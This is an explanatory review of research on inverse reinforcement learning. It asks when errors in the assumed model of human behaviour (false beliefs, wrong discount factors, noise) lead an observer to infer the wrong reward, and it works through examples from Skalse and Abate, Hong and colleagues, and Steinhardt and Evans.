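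Scoring by log-probability doesn't remove the difficulty. If the first model assigns boring work a probability of 99% every day, its total loss is about 5.6, most of it from day 100. A model that has the correct goal but assigns each day's action a probability of only 94%, perhaps because it predicts more days off than the person takes, has a loss of about 6.2. In a longer plan, small errors can accumulate over more days, but the person still reaches the goal only once.

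Steinhardt and Evans consider the objection that real records contain much more detail than the "boring work" in their example. A student who wants to pass an exam reads the chapters on the syllabus and does past papers, while someone who merely enjoys reading has no reason to choose those pages. A model that includes the student's goal should therefore predict many small choices better, so the method should select the correct model after all.

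Steinhardt and Evans call this reasonable but respond with an example from language modelling. Linguistic theory holds that sentences have a tree structure, so researchers expected models built around parse trees to predict the next word best. Simpler models that treated text as a chain, with each word depending on the few before it, predicted better. The tree structure mattered mainly in uncommon sentences with long or nested dependencies, which contributed little to the average score. They think it plausible that plans will turn out the same way.

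Current language models weaken this reply without refuting it. They handle long and nested sentences far better than the old chains did, so getting rare cases right does improve prediction when a model has enough data and flexibility. But they have no built-in parse trees, and we can't tell from their predictive success whether they contain the structure that linguists had in mind. A flexible model of human behaviour could likewise predict day 100 without a separate component that represents what the person wants.

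The objection also assumes that the record includes the revealing details. Steinhardt and Evans point out that most behavioural data covers many people for a short time each, and that the longer records held by internet companies mainly cover online activity. Such a record might show a student reading course notes every evening but leave out the exam and the internship that followed. If day 100 is missing from the record, it can't count as evidence against the model with the wrong goal.

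### Which checks could reveal the error

Some statistical tests, including several that White proposed, can detect a wrong model from the original record. *How Robust Standard Errors Expose Methodological Problems They Do Not Fix* recommends a more general version, which compares the ordinary error bars with the corrected ones and treats a large difference as a sign that the model is wrong. For the driver with the false belief, this compares the variances of 4.3 and 5.2, and 100 mornings would usually be enough to show that the single-weight model is wrong. For the driver who picks at random on 20% of mornings, a standard goodness-of-fit test would need about 2,600 mornings, or ten years of commuting, for an even chance of detecting the problem.

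A failed test shows that some part of the model is wrong but not which part. The researcher may have the driver's beliefs wrong or may have left out a feature, and the record doesn't distinguish the two. Once the researcher adds the bonus for the slow route, the model passes the test. Observing more mornings of the same commute doesn't help either, because the driver keeps making the same mistake.

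Changing the environment is a stronger test. If the slow route closes, the reward of −0.118 per minute predicts that the driver will take the 10-minute route on 44% of mornings, but the real figure is 69%. The reward with the bonus passes this test because its reward per minute is right and the route it values wrongly is closed. To reveal its error, a change has to affect the real and believed journey times differently. Suppose a new bypass cuts the slow route to 11 minutes and the driver doesn't notice. The reward with the bonus predicts that the route's share will rise from 51% to 83%, but it stays at 51%. Telling the driver the real journey time would be a more direct test.

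In the 99-day example, the equivalent test is to offer the person a shortcut to the goal. Steinhardt and Evans note that the model with the wrong goal predicts that the person will ignore the shortcut and keep doing the boring work. They suggest identifying in advance the few predictions that depend most on the reward and focusing on getting those right, instead of averaging over every action.

Rawat and Rust cite two such tests by economists, from 2006 and 2026, in which researchers fitted a model to the control group of a field experiment and accurately predicted how the treatment group would change its behaviour. These results show that a fitted reward can still predict behaviour after a real change in people's circumstances, but not that every mistaken reward would fail such a test. Rawat and Rust also say that little work has yet been done on telling whether poor choices come from false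 beliefs or from an inability to find the best option.

Steinhardt and Evans argue that no amount of such testing would be enough for some people. They imagine a long-term smoker, Bob, who would go on smoking even if a treatment existed that worked for everyone, perhaps because he denies the health risks or expects to relapse whatever he does. A reward function that assigns positive value to smoking predicts Bob's behavior correctly in many circumstances. Yet most people would not want an assistant to offer him cigarettes, because their experience of addiction suggests that he may not value smoking. Steinhardt and Evans conclude that standard methods would not find a person's true values even with unlimited data from randomly chosen hypothetical situations.

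One possible remedy is to give more weight to choices that people make after long thought, expert advice or a trial period, because these may reflect their values better. If Bob's choices changed under those conditions, that would be evidence against the reward inferred from his ordinary behaviour. But this approach adds another assumption about people, that reflection brings their choices closer to what they value. Steinhardt and Evans also regard turning the approach into a safe and practical algorithm as an unsolved problem.

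## Which errors in the human model are harmless, and which can reverse the answer?

The driver who sometimes chose at random and the driver who misjudged the slow route both departed from the human model, but only the false belief reversed the inferred goal. Skalse and Abate (2023) looked for a general way to tell such cases apart. For each of the three common human models, they worked out which departures leave the inferred reward correct.

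### What counts as harmless

Skalse and Abate write g for the rule that really turns a person's reward into a policy, and f for the rule the observer assumes. If the true reward is R\*, the observer sees the policy g(R\*) and looks for a reward R that would explain it:

f(R) = g(R\*).

The assumed rule f is *robust* to g if, for every possible true reward R\*, every R that satisfies this equation is equivalent to R\*. This is a demanding guarantee, because it fails if there is even one true reward for which the observer could infer a reward that isn't equivalent to it.

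Two further conditions exclude awkward cases. First, the observer must also infer a reward equivalent to the true one when the person really does follow f. Without this condition, f could predict the same behaviour for two very different rewards and still look safe, as long as people who follow g never behaved that way. Second, g must never produce behaviour that f treats as impossible, since no reward would fit it and the outcome would depend on the details of the program. Strictly, this excludes a driver who never takes one of the roads, because the noisy models give every action some probability. Skalse and Abate expect most sensible programs to handle this case by treating that road as very unlikely.

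Two rewards are equivalent in a weak sense if they have the same optimal policies in the given environment, and in a stricter sense if they order all policies the same way. Suppose one reward values three routes at −10, −12 and −15, and another values them at −10, −15 and −12. The first route is best under both rewards, but the order of the other two differs. Weak equivalence is enough for a machine that can always find the best policy. In a large environment, however, a program usually has to settle for a fairly good policy, so it needs a reward that orders imperfect policies correctly.

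Skalse and Abate prove that two rewards rank policies in the same order exactly when some combination of potential shaping, redistribution over next states, and multiplication by a positive number can turn one into the other. The proof uses the fact that a policy's expected total reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state. Two such sums rank every policy alike only if one is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant.

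### The central lemma

The main tool in the paper is a lemma that describes every error a human model can absorb. Provided that f gives equivalent rewards when it is correct, f is robust to a different rule g exactly when

g(R) = f(t(R)),

where t is some function that replaces each reward with an equivalent one. In other words, a person with reward R must behave just as the model predicts for someone with an equivalent reward.

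To prove this, first suppose g has this form. The observer then recovers either t(R) or a reward that produces the same behaviour under f, and both are equivalent to R. Conversely, suppose f is robust to g. Then f could produce the person's behaviour from some reward R′. Since f is robust to g, R′ must be equivalent to R. Defining t(R) = R′ for each R gives the formula.

We can therefore find the harmless errors by listing the changes to the reward that don't matter under the chosen standard and working out how each one alters the predicted behaviour. Changes that don't alter the behaviour yield no harmless errors. So a human model can tolerate errors only if its predictions depend on some detail of the reward that the standard ignores.

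A wrong model cannot recover information that is missing from the person's behaviour. If two people have non-equivalent rewards but behave identically, the observer will give the same answer for both and must be wrong about at least one.

### Assuming perfect behaviour

An observer who assumes optimality cannot tolerate any error in the human model. Perfect behaviour reveals at most which actions are optimal in each state, and the weaker standard requires all of that information.

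If a person takes a slower road even occasionally, the observer has to conclude that this road is as good as the fastest one, as with the earlier record of six, three and one.

Under the stricter standard, the optimality model fails even when people act optimally. With three states and two actions in each, there are only 27 possible patterns of optimal actions, but infinitely many ways to order the policies.

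### When the most likely action is the best one

The Boltzmann-rational model does much better under the weaker standard. Skalse and Abate prove that it recovers the right optimal policies for anyone who gives every action some probability and whose most likely actions in each state are exactly the best ones. This holds even if the person makes bad mistakes as often as small ones, whereas the model assumes that worse mistakes are rarer.

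For example, a driver chooses at home among three separate roads that take 10, 12 and 15 minutes, and uses them on 80%, 5% and 15% of mornings, respectively. The driver prefers shorter trips but often takes the slowest road out of habit. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality with a rationality parameter of 1, and sets the reward for the 10-minute road at zero, infers rewards of −2.8 for the 12-minute road and −1.7 for the 15-minute road. The observer identifies the best road correctly but ranks the other two in the wrong order.

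This condition explains the results for the two mistaken drivers. The driver who picks at random on some mornings still takes the fastest road most often, so the observer correctly infers that it is the best. The driver who believes that the 15-minute road takes 9 minutes takes it on 51% of mornings, so the observer wrongly concludes that it is the best. The condition in Skalse and Abate's theorem is necessary as well as sufficient, so the guarantee fails if a rule can make the most likely action differ from the best one.

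For a single choice like this, the maximum causal entropy model makes the same predictions as the Boltzmann-rational one. Over a sequence of choices, their predictions can differ enough to make an observer who assumes the wrong model misidentify the best option. Suppose one action leads to a single path worth 0, and another leads to a branch of ten paths worth 1 each. A Boltzmann-rational person with a rationality parameter of 1 enters the branch 73% of the time and then picks evenly among the ten paths, so the most likely action is always a best one. An observer who assumes maximum causal entropy would expect the person to enter the branch ten times as often as they take the single path if all eleven paths were equally good. The actual ratio is only 2.7 to 1, so the observer infers that each path in the branch is worth 1.3 less than the single path and wrongly concludes that the single path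 is best.

This mistake can arise when a person follows one standard noisy model and the observer assumes the other, even if the person has no false beliefs or bad habits. Under the weaker standard, the maximum causal entropy model tolerates some errors, but only when the person's behaviour matches what the model predicts for some reward with the same optimal policies as the true one. Skalse and Abate found no simple description of the people who meet this condition. They rank the model's robustness between that of the Boltzmann-rational model and the optimality model.

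### Why a wrong rationality parameter does no harm

Under the stricter standard, the observer can recover the full policy ordering with either noisy model if only the rationality parameter is wrong, but not if the model has any other error.

The lemma explains why. Of the three kinds of change that preserve the ordering, potential shaping and redistribution have no effect on behaviour in either noisy model, so neither makes any error in the human model harmless. That leaves multiplication by a positive number. As with the choice of routes, doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling the rationality parameter. Doubling the rewards doubles the value of every action in the Boltzmann-rational model, and doubles the weight of reward relative to randomness in the maximum causal entropy model. An observer who assumes the wrong parameter therefore infers the true reward multiplied by a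 positive constant, and the ordering of policies stays the same.

This tolerance is hard to avoid in any model where small changes in the reward produce only small changes in behaviour. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that such a model would predict the same behaviour for every reward if it ignored the reward's scale. We could shrink any reward towards zero without changing the prediction, so the prediction would have to match the one for a reward of zero. A useful model of this kind must therefore change its prediction when at least some rewards are rescaled, even though rescaling never changes the policy ordering.

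A wrong parameter is harmless only if all we do with the reward is rank policies by their expected reward. Villin and colleagues score a policy by its reward plus a bonus for randomness. The assumed parameter sets the size of that bonus, so a wrong parameter adds to the error in their bounds.

### When carefulness varies

Skalse and Abate allow the rationality parameter to depend on the person's reward function, so someone might be more careful when pursuing some goals than others. But for any one reward function, the parameter must have the same value in every state.

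Suppose a driver loses one point per minute and passes two junctions on the way to work. At the first, both roads lead to the second junction, and one takes 2 minutes longer. At the second, both roads lead to the office, and one takes 6 minutes longer. The driver is alert at the first junction, with a rationality parameter of 1, and distracted at the second, with a parameter of 0.2.

| Junction | Real cost of the slower road | Share of mornings on the faster road | Inferred cost, assuming a parameter of 1 |
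|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 88% | 2.0 |
| Second | 6 | 77% | 1.2 |

The observer takes the extra mistakes at the second junction as a sign that mistakes there matter less. The observer therefore ranks a trip with a mistake only at the second junction above one with a mistake only at the first, even though the former takes 4 minutes longer. This error is more than a change of scale, because no single multiplier turns penalties of 2 and 6 into 2 and 1.2.

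The inferred reward still identifies the best route, because the driver usually takes the faster road at each junction. But if an assistant could warn the driver at only one junction and used this reward to choose the one where a mistake would be more serious, it would choose the wrong one. The inference fails in this way whenever people are less careful where mistakes are most serious, for instance because those situations are stressful or unfamiliar.

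### A wrong discount factor

A human model also includes assumptions about how heavily people discount the future and where their actions lead. Skalse and Abate prove that if a model's predictions are unaffected by potential shaping, it isn't robust to any error in the discount factor, even under the weaker standard. The only exception is an environment where actions don't affect what happens next. Likewise, a model whose predictions are unaffected by redistribution isn't robust to any error in the dynamics.

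These results cover all three common models and many others. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* points out that any rule that computes behaviour from the optimal action values Q\* has the same problem with dynamics. A more realistic account of how people use those values to choose actions would therefore not remove the problem.

Skalse and Abate found the result for the discount factor surprising, because researchers often choose that number somewhat arbitrarily. The factor a person used is also hard to work out afterwards. In their later paper, they add that published estimates of how people discount future rewards vary fairly widely.

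The example has three states. A person starts in state 0 and can go straight to state 2 or visit state 1 on the way. The table gives illustrative numbers for two possible rewards.

| | Reward A | Reward B |
|---|---|---|
| State 0 to state 2 | 10 | 10 |
| State 0 to state 1 | 3 | 183 |
| State 1 to state 2 | 6 | −194 |
| Value of the detour, discount factor 0.90 | 8.40 | 8.40 |
| Value of the detour, discount factor 0.89 | 8.34 | 10.34 |

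Reward B is reward A after potential shaping for a discount factor of 0.90. The shaping adds 180 to the first step of the detour and subtracts 200 from the second, and these changes cancel when the second step is discounted by 0.90. A Boltzmann-rational person who discounts by 0.90 takes the direct route about 83% of the time under either reward.

An observer who assumes a factor of 0.89 will infer the same reward for both people, and under that reward the direct route is better. But at 0.89 the changes no longer cancel, and someone with reward B should take the detour. The observer is therefore wrong about that person's best route.

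Evaluating the answer at the people's real discount factor does not restore the guarantee. The observer could have inferred rewards of −174.94 for the first step of the detour and 206 for the second. At the assumed discount factor of 0.89, these rewards fit the behaviour perfectly and the detour is worth 8.40. At the real factor of 0.90, the detour is worth 10.46, which makes it better than the direct route for a person who would normally avoid the detour.

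### Slippery ground

Skalse and Abate's example of wrong dynamics is a grid on which a person can move up, down, left or right. Opposite edges are joined, so someone who leaves on the right comes back on the left. Every move goes where the person intends when the grid is dry, but when it is slippery, a move to the right ends up directly right, up and right, or down and right, with equal probability. The other moves slip sideways in the same way.

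The person's reward depends on which neighbouring square they land on. The numbers below are one choice that produces the effect.

| Square reached | Rightward reward | Leftward reward |
|---|---|---|
| Directly right | +1 | −1 |
| Up and right, or down and right | +1 | +2 |
| Directly up or down | 0 | 0 |
| Up and left, or down and left | −1 | −2 |
| Directly left | −1 | +1 |

On the slippery grid, trying to go right earns an average of 1 under both the rightward reward and the leftward reward, for which the average is (−1 + 2 + 2) / 3. Both rewards give an average of −1 for trying to go left and 0 for trying to go up or down. Under either noisy model with a rationality parameter of 1, people with either reward try to go right 53% of the time, up or down 20% each, and left 7%. On the dry grid nobody lands on a diagonal square, and the two rewards are exact opposites.

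Suppose the grid is dry but a person with the leftward reward believes it is slippery. This person keeps trying to go right, hoping to land on a diagonal square, and loses a point each time. An observer who knows the grid is dry, and assumes the person knows it too, infers a reward of +1 for going right and −1 for going left. This reverses the whole policy ordering. A machine that optimized the inferred reward would go right at every step and lose a point each time under the person's true reward.

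The mistake can also be the observer's. If a person with the rightward reward knows that the grid is dry but the observer thinks it is slippery, both rewards in the table fit the person's behaviour equally well. If the program happens to return the leftward reward, a machine that uses it on the dry grid will go left.

### How much the theorems rule out

These theorems establish when a guarantee exists. Without one, the observer may still infer a good reward for most people, because a single counterexample is enough to break robustness.

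The theorems also assume unlimited data. Suppose a driver chooses among the 10-, 12- and 15-minute roads at random on 99% of mornings, and follows the maximum-entropy rule with a cost of 0.397 per minute on the rest. The 10-minute road is still the most likely choice, so the Boltzmann-rational model would eventually identify it as the best. But the driver chooses it only about a third of a percentage point more often than the 12-minute road. That difference would take roughly 225,000 mornings, or more than 600 years of daily commuting, to reach twice its standard error.

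The framework also requires that some reward fits the behaviour exactly. Most real applications restrict the reward, for example to a weighted sum of features, and then often no reward fits exactly. The theorems do not cover those cases, and the outcome can be better than they would suggest. When travel time was the only feature, the inferred penalty per minute for the driver who sometimes picked at random was too low but still positive. Any positive penalty ranks policies by their average travel time, so the policy ordering was exactly right. For the driver with the false belief, the same restriction led to the worst possible error, because the inferred penalty was negative and reversed the entire ordering.

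Restricting which rewards are allowed can also rule out the pairs of rewards used in the counterexamples. Skalse and Abate note that a wrong discount factor may be harmless if only one transition in the environment carries any reward. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* makes a similar point about rewards that depend only on the state and the action, as Villin and colleagues define them. Under that restriction, the two grid rewards become identical, because both give 1 for trying to go right on slippery ground, and the general theorem about wrong dynamics no longer applies.

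But this restriction doesn't make it safe to assume the wrong dynamics. The Boltzmann-rational model would keep the full ordering only if, for every allowed reward, the person's behaviour under the real dynamics matched what the model predicts under the wrong dynamics with some other rationality parameter. Few errors about the dynamics would satisfy that. The person's true reward must also belong to the allowed set. If we know only that it probably does, and the program always chooses from that set when it can, any guarantee for the set holds with the same probability.

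In this framework, two rewards are either equivalent or not. An inferred reward fails the stricter standard whether it swaps two nearly equal policies or reverses the whole ordering. In 2023 Skalse and Abate thought a nearly correct discount factor would probably lead to a nearly correct ordering, but they could not test this without a graded measure of the distance between two rewards.

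## Does a small error in the human model cause only a small error in the reward?

Two papers give opposite answers to this question. In 2022, Hong and colleagues concluded that inferred rewards become more accurate as human models improve, under conditions they consider reasonable. In the 2024 paper that supplied the graded measure missing from their earlier work, Skalse and Abate concluded that even an arbitrarily small error in the human model can leave the inferred reward almost unrelated to the true one. The answer matters because nobody will ever have a perfect model of human behaviour. If the error in the reward shrinks along with the error in the model, advances in psychology that improve the model will also make inferred rewards more trustworthy. Otherwise, even a very good model could be useless for inferring rewards.

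### A person built to fit the record

Hong and colleagues measure the error in a human model by the KL divergence from the person's real choices to the predicted ones. Their strictest version takes the largest divergence over all states and all possible rewards, so it is small only if the model is nearly right in every case. They prove that when people choose from a continuous range of actions, an error that is small even by this measure can cause a large error in the inferred reward. For any record and any assumed model, they can construct a person who differs from the model by as little as we like, yet for whom the squared error in the inferred reward is more than half the largest squared distance between any two allowed rewards.

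(That constant is too large. An estimate in the middle of the allowed range can't be wrong by more than half the range, so its squared error is at most a quarter of the maximum. But the construction does reach the worst error that a given estimate allows.)

In one example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1. An unknown parameter θ, also between 0 and 1, determines whether the person prefers low or high numbers. The observer sees the person pick 1 and infers that θ is close to 1. But suppose that people with θ below 0.001, who usually favour low numbers, are about a billion times as likely as the model predicts to pick a number in a tiny interval around 1. An observer who knew this would conclude from the same choice that θ is close to 0.

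The habit can leave the person's behaviour almost unchanged. If the interval is a trillionth wide, a hand calculation gives about three choices in 10,000 inside it and a KL divergence from the model of only about 0.006.

This also makes the theorem less alarming. A typical record from such a person would contain only ordinary choices, mostly low ones, and would lead the observer to roughly the right θ. The proof instead starts from a fixed record and constructs a person to suit it. Hong and colleagues require every recorded action to be the person's most likely one, to rule out flukes, but on a continuous range the most likely number can still be one the person almost never picks. They call the construction adversarial and doubt that it would arise in practice. The construction also doesn't work for a driver choosing among three roads, because making one road much more likely would greatly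 increase the KL divergence.

### A limit on the error

The main result of Hong and colleagues is a reassuring one. It uses a milder measure of the model's error, which considers only the person's true reward and averages the KL divergence over the states that the person visits. On average over possible records,

squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × KL divergence.

Here c comes from a condition called *strong log-concavity*. If we plot the logarithm of an action's probability against a reward parameter, such as the penalty per minute, the curve must bend downwards everywhere at least as sharply as a parabola with curvature c. When c is large, a small change in the reward noticeably worsens the fit, so the data determine the reward well.

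With unlimited data, the bound has a short proof. The model's average loss on the person's choices is at least the entropy of the person's behaviour, and at the true reward it exceeds that entropy by exactly the KL divergence. The program infers the reward with the lowest loss, so the loss at the true reward is higher than at the inferred one by at most the KL divergence. Strong log-concavity means this difference is at least c/2 times the squared distance between the two rewards, so the squared distance is at most 2/c times the KL divergence. This argument needs the condition only for the assumed model, where an observer can check it. Hong and colleagues impose it on the person's real policy as well.

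For the short commute, with routes of 10, 12 and 15 minutes, the curvature is the variance of the model's predicted journey times. If we consider only costs between −0.4 and 0.4 per minute, c is about 2.3. We can then compare the bound with the errors for the two mistaken drivers, whose true cost is 0.397 per minute.

| Driver | KL divergence at the true cost | Largest error allowed by the bound | Actual error |
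|---|---|---|---|
| Picks at random on 20% of mornings | 0.015 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Believes the slow route takes 9 minutes | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.52 |

For the driver who sometimes picks at random, the bound is nearly exact, and it guarantees that the observer infers a dislike of travelling. For the driver with the false belief, the bound allows the inferred preference to reverse, and it does reverse. The KL divergence in that case is 0.59, which is not a small error. On this commute, only a divergence below about 0.18 would guarantee the right sign.

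Hong and colleagues describe their condition intuitively as a requirement that if raising a reward parameter has made an action less attractive, raising it further must not make the action attractive again. For example, making chocolate more rewarding won't cause someone who already prefers it to switch to vanilla.

They also give a simple counterexample. On a grid of nine squares, the value of moving up from the centre is the larger of θ and 10 − θ. Moving up is best when θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between, as we would expect if the alternative were worth 6. A noisy chooser would then move up 98% of the time when θ is 0 or 10, and 27% of the time when θ is 5. An observer who sees only this choice can't tell 0 from 10, and a slight error in the human model could shift the estimate from one to the other.

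The same thing can happen on ordinary roads. In the first example of the driver with three routes, the motorway is best for someone who minds a turn less than 1.25 extra minutes of driving, and the river road is best for someone who minds it more than 5 extra minutes. If one road out of home led to both, drivers who minded turns very little or very much would take it, while those in between would head for the avenue. The driver's next choice of road would then distinguish the two extremes. When each action has one certain result, the log-probability of a whole path in the maximum-entropy model never has two separate peaks, so complete paths avoid the difficulty that a single choice can cause.

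### False beliefs and short-sightedness

Hong and colleagues then ask how large the KL divergence is for two particular biases. In both cases the person follows the soft Bellman equations, but with a wrong number in them. Suppose first that the person has false beliefs about where actions lead. Let A be the number of actions, R the largest reward in absolute size, γ the discount factor, and Δ the largest total difference between the believed and the real next-state probabilities for any action. Then

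KL divergence ≤ 2AR Δ / (1 − γ)².

For a person who discounts the future by γ₁ when the observer assumes γ₂,

KL divergence ≤ 2AR |γ₁ − γ₂| / ((1 − γ₁)(1 − γ₂)).

Both limits shrink to zero as the bias does, but they are too loose to be much use as numerical guarantees. With four actions, a largest reward of 1, and discount factors of 0.99 and 0.95, the second limit is 640. By comparison, the KL divergence is only 3.8 for a badly wrong model that gives one of four actions a probability of 99.7% and each of the others 0.1%, when the person actually picks evenly among all four.

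The denominators make both limits very loose. A bias affects the value of every later step, and with a discount factor of 0.99 the proof has to allow for about a hundred steps. If a person believes that a move goes astray 29% of the time and the real figure is 30%, Δ is 0.02 and the first limit is 1,600. For discount factors near 0.99, the second limit falls to 0.1 only if the two factors agree to about one part in a million. The formulas therefore support the claim that less bias means less error, but a researcher can't use them to judge whether a given model is good enough.

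### Gridworlds and a lunar lander

Hong and colleagues measured the errors directly in experiments. The first set used three grids, each eight squares by four, with walls, lava, a goal worth 3 points and a waypoint worth 1. The waypoint is often closer and safer than the goal, but anyone who enters it stays there. Moves go in an unintended direction 30% of the time. The observer knows everything except the value of the goal, which could be anywhere from 1 to 4.

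Hong and colleagues simulated two biased people. One underestimated the chance of slipping and so headed for the goal when the waypoint was the better choice. The other was short-sighted and stopped at the waypoint too readily. As either bias increased, the error in the inferred value of the goal rose gradually, and small KL divergences always came with small errors. The KL divergence also predicted the error better than the size of the bias did. The same false belief about slipping caused a larger error on one grid than on the others, but it also changed behaviour more there.

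The second set used Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The unknown number was the pad's horizontal position. Simulated players either misjudged how strongly the engines push sideways or had not finished learning the game. The results followed the same pattern as in the first set.

Hong and colleagues then collected games from ten people and trained a program to imitate them. The players tended to misjudge gravity, and often crashed before moving far enough sideways to reach a pad that wasn't in the middle. An observer who assumes near-perfect play will misread such crashes. The researchers mixed a model of near-perfect play with the imitation in different proportions, shifting the assumed human model gradually from the first to the second. The error in the inferred position of the pad fell as the model improved, and a small error in the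 model never produced a very bad estimate.

This is evidence for stability, but in an easy setting. Each task had a single unknown number within a known range, so no combination of rewards could mimic another. In the grids, the true value was 3 and the observer considered only values from 1 to 4, so the squared error could not have exceeded 4 whatever the person did. The mixing procedure also moves the assumed model directly towards the correct one, while psychologists who improve a model of human behaviour may fix one fault and leave or add another. The ten players contributed to one averaged policy, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method would work for each player.

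### When are two rewards close?

Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues measure the error in the reward by the squared distance between two lists of reward values, which is a poor guide to whether a machine could safely use one reward in place of the other. Doubling every reward changes the values a great deal but doesn't change how the policies are ranked. A tiny reward function and its negative have almost identical values but rank all policies in opposite orders.

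Their alternative is the *STARC distance*, which they had introduced with other colleagues in 2023. It takes three steps to calculate:

1. For each reward, consider all the rewards that differ from it only by potential shaping and redistribution over next states, and take the one whose list of numbers has the smallest length (the square root of the sum of the squares). This removes everything that has no effect on behaviour in the given environment.
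2. Divide the result by its length, so that the scale no longer matters.
3. Take half the distance between the two results.

The distance is 0 when the two rewards order all policies the same way, and 1 when they order them in opposite ways.

On the short commute, where the driver makes only one choice, the first step subtracts the average reward. A driver who loses a point per minute has rewards of −10, −12 and −15. Subtracting the average gives 2.33, 0.33 and −2.67, and dividing by the norm gives 0.66, 0.09 and −0.75. In the earlier example, an observer who allowed for a "view" on the slow route gave the driver with the false belief a bonus worth six minutes. That bonus changes the rewards to −10, −12 and −9, which standardise to 0.15, −0.77 and 0.62. The STARC distance between the two reward functions is 0.85, even though the observer's model fits the driver's behaviour perfectly.

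If travel time is the only feature, the two measures can disagree completely:

| True cost per minute | Inferred cost | Squared difference | STARC distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.397 | 0.294 | 0.011 | 0 |
| 0.397 | 0.794 | 0.16 | 0 |
| 0.397 | −0.118 | 0.27 | 1 |
| 0.001 | −0.001 | 0.000004 | 1 |

Skalse and Abate justify their measure, the STARC distance, by how much a person can lose when a machine uses the wrong reward. Suppose the machine replaces one policy with another that the inferred reward rates at least as highly. The person's worst-case loss, as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies, lies between two constant multiples of the STARC distance. A small distance is therefore necessary and sufficient for a small worst-case loss, and any other measure that bounds the loss in both directions agrees with the STARC distance up to constant factors.

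Hong and colleagues considered measuring performance but decided against it, because an inferred reward is meant for new environments and someone could always design one that magnifies a small disagreement between two rewards. The STARC distance avoids this problem because it is defined for one specified environment and discount factor. Hong and colleagues suggested a different measure, EPIC, for future work, but Skalse and Abate show that EPIC treats redistribution as a real difference. Two rewards that produce the same behavior under every standard human model may therefore be almost as far apart as possible under EPIC, so the inference has no useful guarantee under that measure even when the human model is exactly right.

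### How a tiny error can do so much damage

Using this measure, Skalse and Abate find that a human model is safe against every small change in behaviour if and only if rewards that are far apart always produce behaviour that is far apart. Otherwise, a small change could make a person with one reward look like a person with a very different one.

They prove that no continuous human model meets this condition. A model is continuous if tiny changes in the reward cause only tiny changes in behaviour, as in both of the noisy models. Some arbitrarily small changes in behaviour can reverse the inferred policy ordering, as the last row of the table shows. Drivers who lose 0.001 points per minute and drivers who gain 0.001 both take each of the three routes on about a third of mornings, and their shares differ by less than 0.2 percentage points. An error of that size in the human model can make us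 mistake one kind of driver for the other.

A reversed reward matters little for a driver who is nearly indifferent, since that driver loses almost nothing by taking the wrong route. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the longer version of this work, accepts that the proof relies on rewards very close to zero, which people are unlikely to have. But behaviour depends only on the product of the reward and the rationality parameter, so a driver who takes the three routes almost equally often may not care about time, or may care a great deal and be very bad at choosing routes. For the second driver, a reversed reward would be a serious mistake.

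Requiring the numbers in the reward to have some minimum size doesn't help either, because potential shaping can make them large without changing behaviour. For example, a reward might give 1,000 points for reaching a junction, take them away on the next road, and also include a tiny penalty for travelling. Only the penalty affects behaviour, and it is still close to zero.

The two results about specific parameters are more worrying because they concern mistakes that researchers often make. Skalse and Abate prove that if a human model's predictions are unaffected by potential shaping, and actions make a difference in the environment, then any error in the assumed discount factor means that no bound below 0.5 can be guaranteed on the STARC distance between the inferred reward and the true one. They prove the same for errors in the assumed dynamics when the model's predictions are unaffected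 by redistribution. Their earlier theorems showed that such errors can make the exact policy ordering incorrect. The new ones show that even a nearly correct discount factor doesn't guarantee a nearly correct ordering.

When the discount factor is slightly wrong, some pairs of people behave identically but have rewards that are almost as far apart as possible, at a distance close to 1. The observer infers the same reward for both people, so the inferred reward must be at least about 0.5 away from the true reward of one of them, which is where the figure of 0.5 comes from.

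Skalse and Abate describe rewards at a distance of 0.5 as nearly orthogonal, meaning almost unrelated. This is slightly exaggerated, because by their own formula a distance of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees between the standardised rewards, while orthogonal rewards are 0.71 apart. Still, a guarantee that permits an angle of 60 degrees would not reassure someone whose car will act on the inferred reward.

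### Why both results can be true

The limit for short-sighted people seems to contradict the theorem about discount factors. According to Hong and colleagues, a small enough error in the discount factor causes only a small change in behaviour and therefore, given their condition, only a small error in the reward, whereas Skalse and Abate conclude that no error in the discount factor is small enough to ensure this.

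The limit never rules out the counterexample, however small the error, because it contains the product of the largest reward and the difference between the discount factors. The counterexample's rewards grow as fast as that difference shrinks, so the product never becomes small. In the earlier three-state example, the direct route was worth about 1.6 points more than the detour. To make the detour worth more, potential shaping has to move about 170 points between its two steps when the discount factors differ by 0.01, and about 1,600 when they differ by 0.001.

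Dividing all the rewards by a thousand or more would cap them, but it would also shrink the real advantage of the direct route to about a thousandth of a point, so the person would choose almost at random. Hong and colleagues would call the resulting error small because the numbers are small. Skalse and Abate rescale rewards before comparing them, so the division would not affect their comparison.

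This suggests that a guarantee could be restored by requiring that the rewards as a whole are not too large and that the part affecting behaviour is not too small. In the two noisy models, rewards that differ in this part always produce different behaviour. Because the models are also continuous, rewards within these limits that are at least a fixed STARC distance apart can't produce arbitrarily similar behaviour. So for any STARC distance we are willing to tolerate, a small enough error in behaviour, or in the discount factor, keeps the error in the reward within it. The argument doesn't establish how small is small enough, and in a large environment the required error might be far smaller than a researcher could achieve.

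Skalse and Abate also criticise the assumption that only one reward fits the record best, which most real problems violate. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is strong but treat ambiguity as a separate issue from errors in the human model. The two are hard to separate because the constant c depends on both. Villin and colleagues show that the curvature of the fit is zero in exactly the directions where potential shaping, or a reward in an unreachable state, leaves behaviour unchanged. If the set of allowed rewards includes such directions, c is zero and the bound is infinite.

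Even without perfect ambiguity, enlarging the set of possible rewards quickly weakens the bound. On the short commute, adding a second feature, the supposed view from the slow route, reduces c from about 2.3 to about 0.02, because the slow route is also the longest, which makes the two features hard to separate. For the driver with the false belief, the bound on the squared error rises from 0.5 to about 60. The actual squared error also rises, from 0.27 to 5.7, all of it from an inferred liking for the view that the driver does not have.

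A researcher can remove the ambiguity by adopting a convention. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* allows several conventions besides setting the reward for doing nothing to zero. One fixes the average reward in each state, and another, for medical decisions, sets rewards relative to the known results of standard care. Choosing a convention gives the single answer that Hong and colleagues assume, but that answer may not be the person's own reward.

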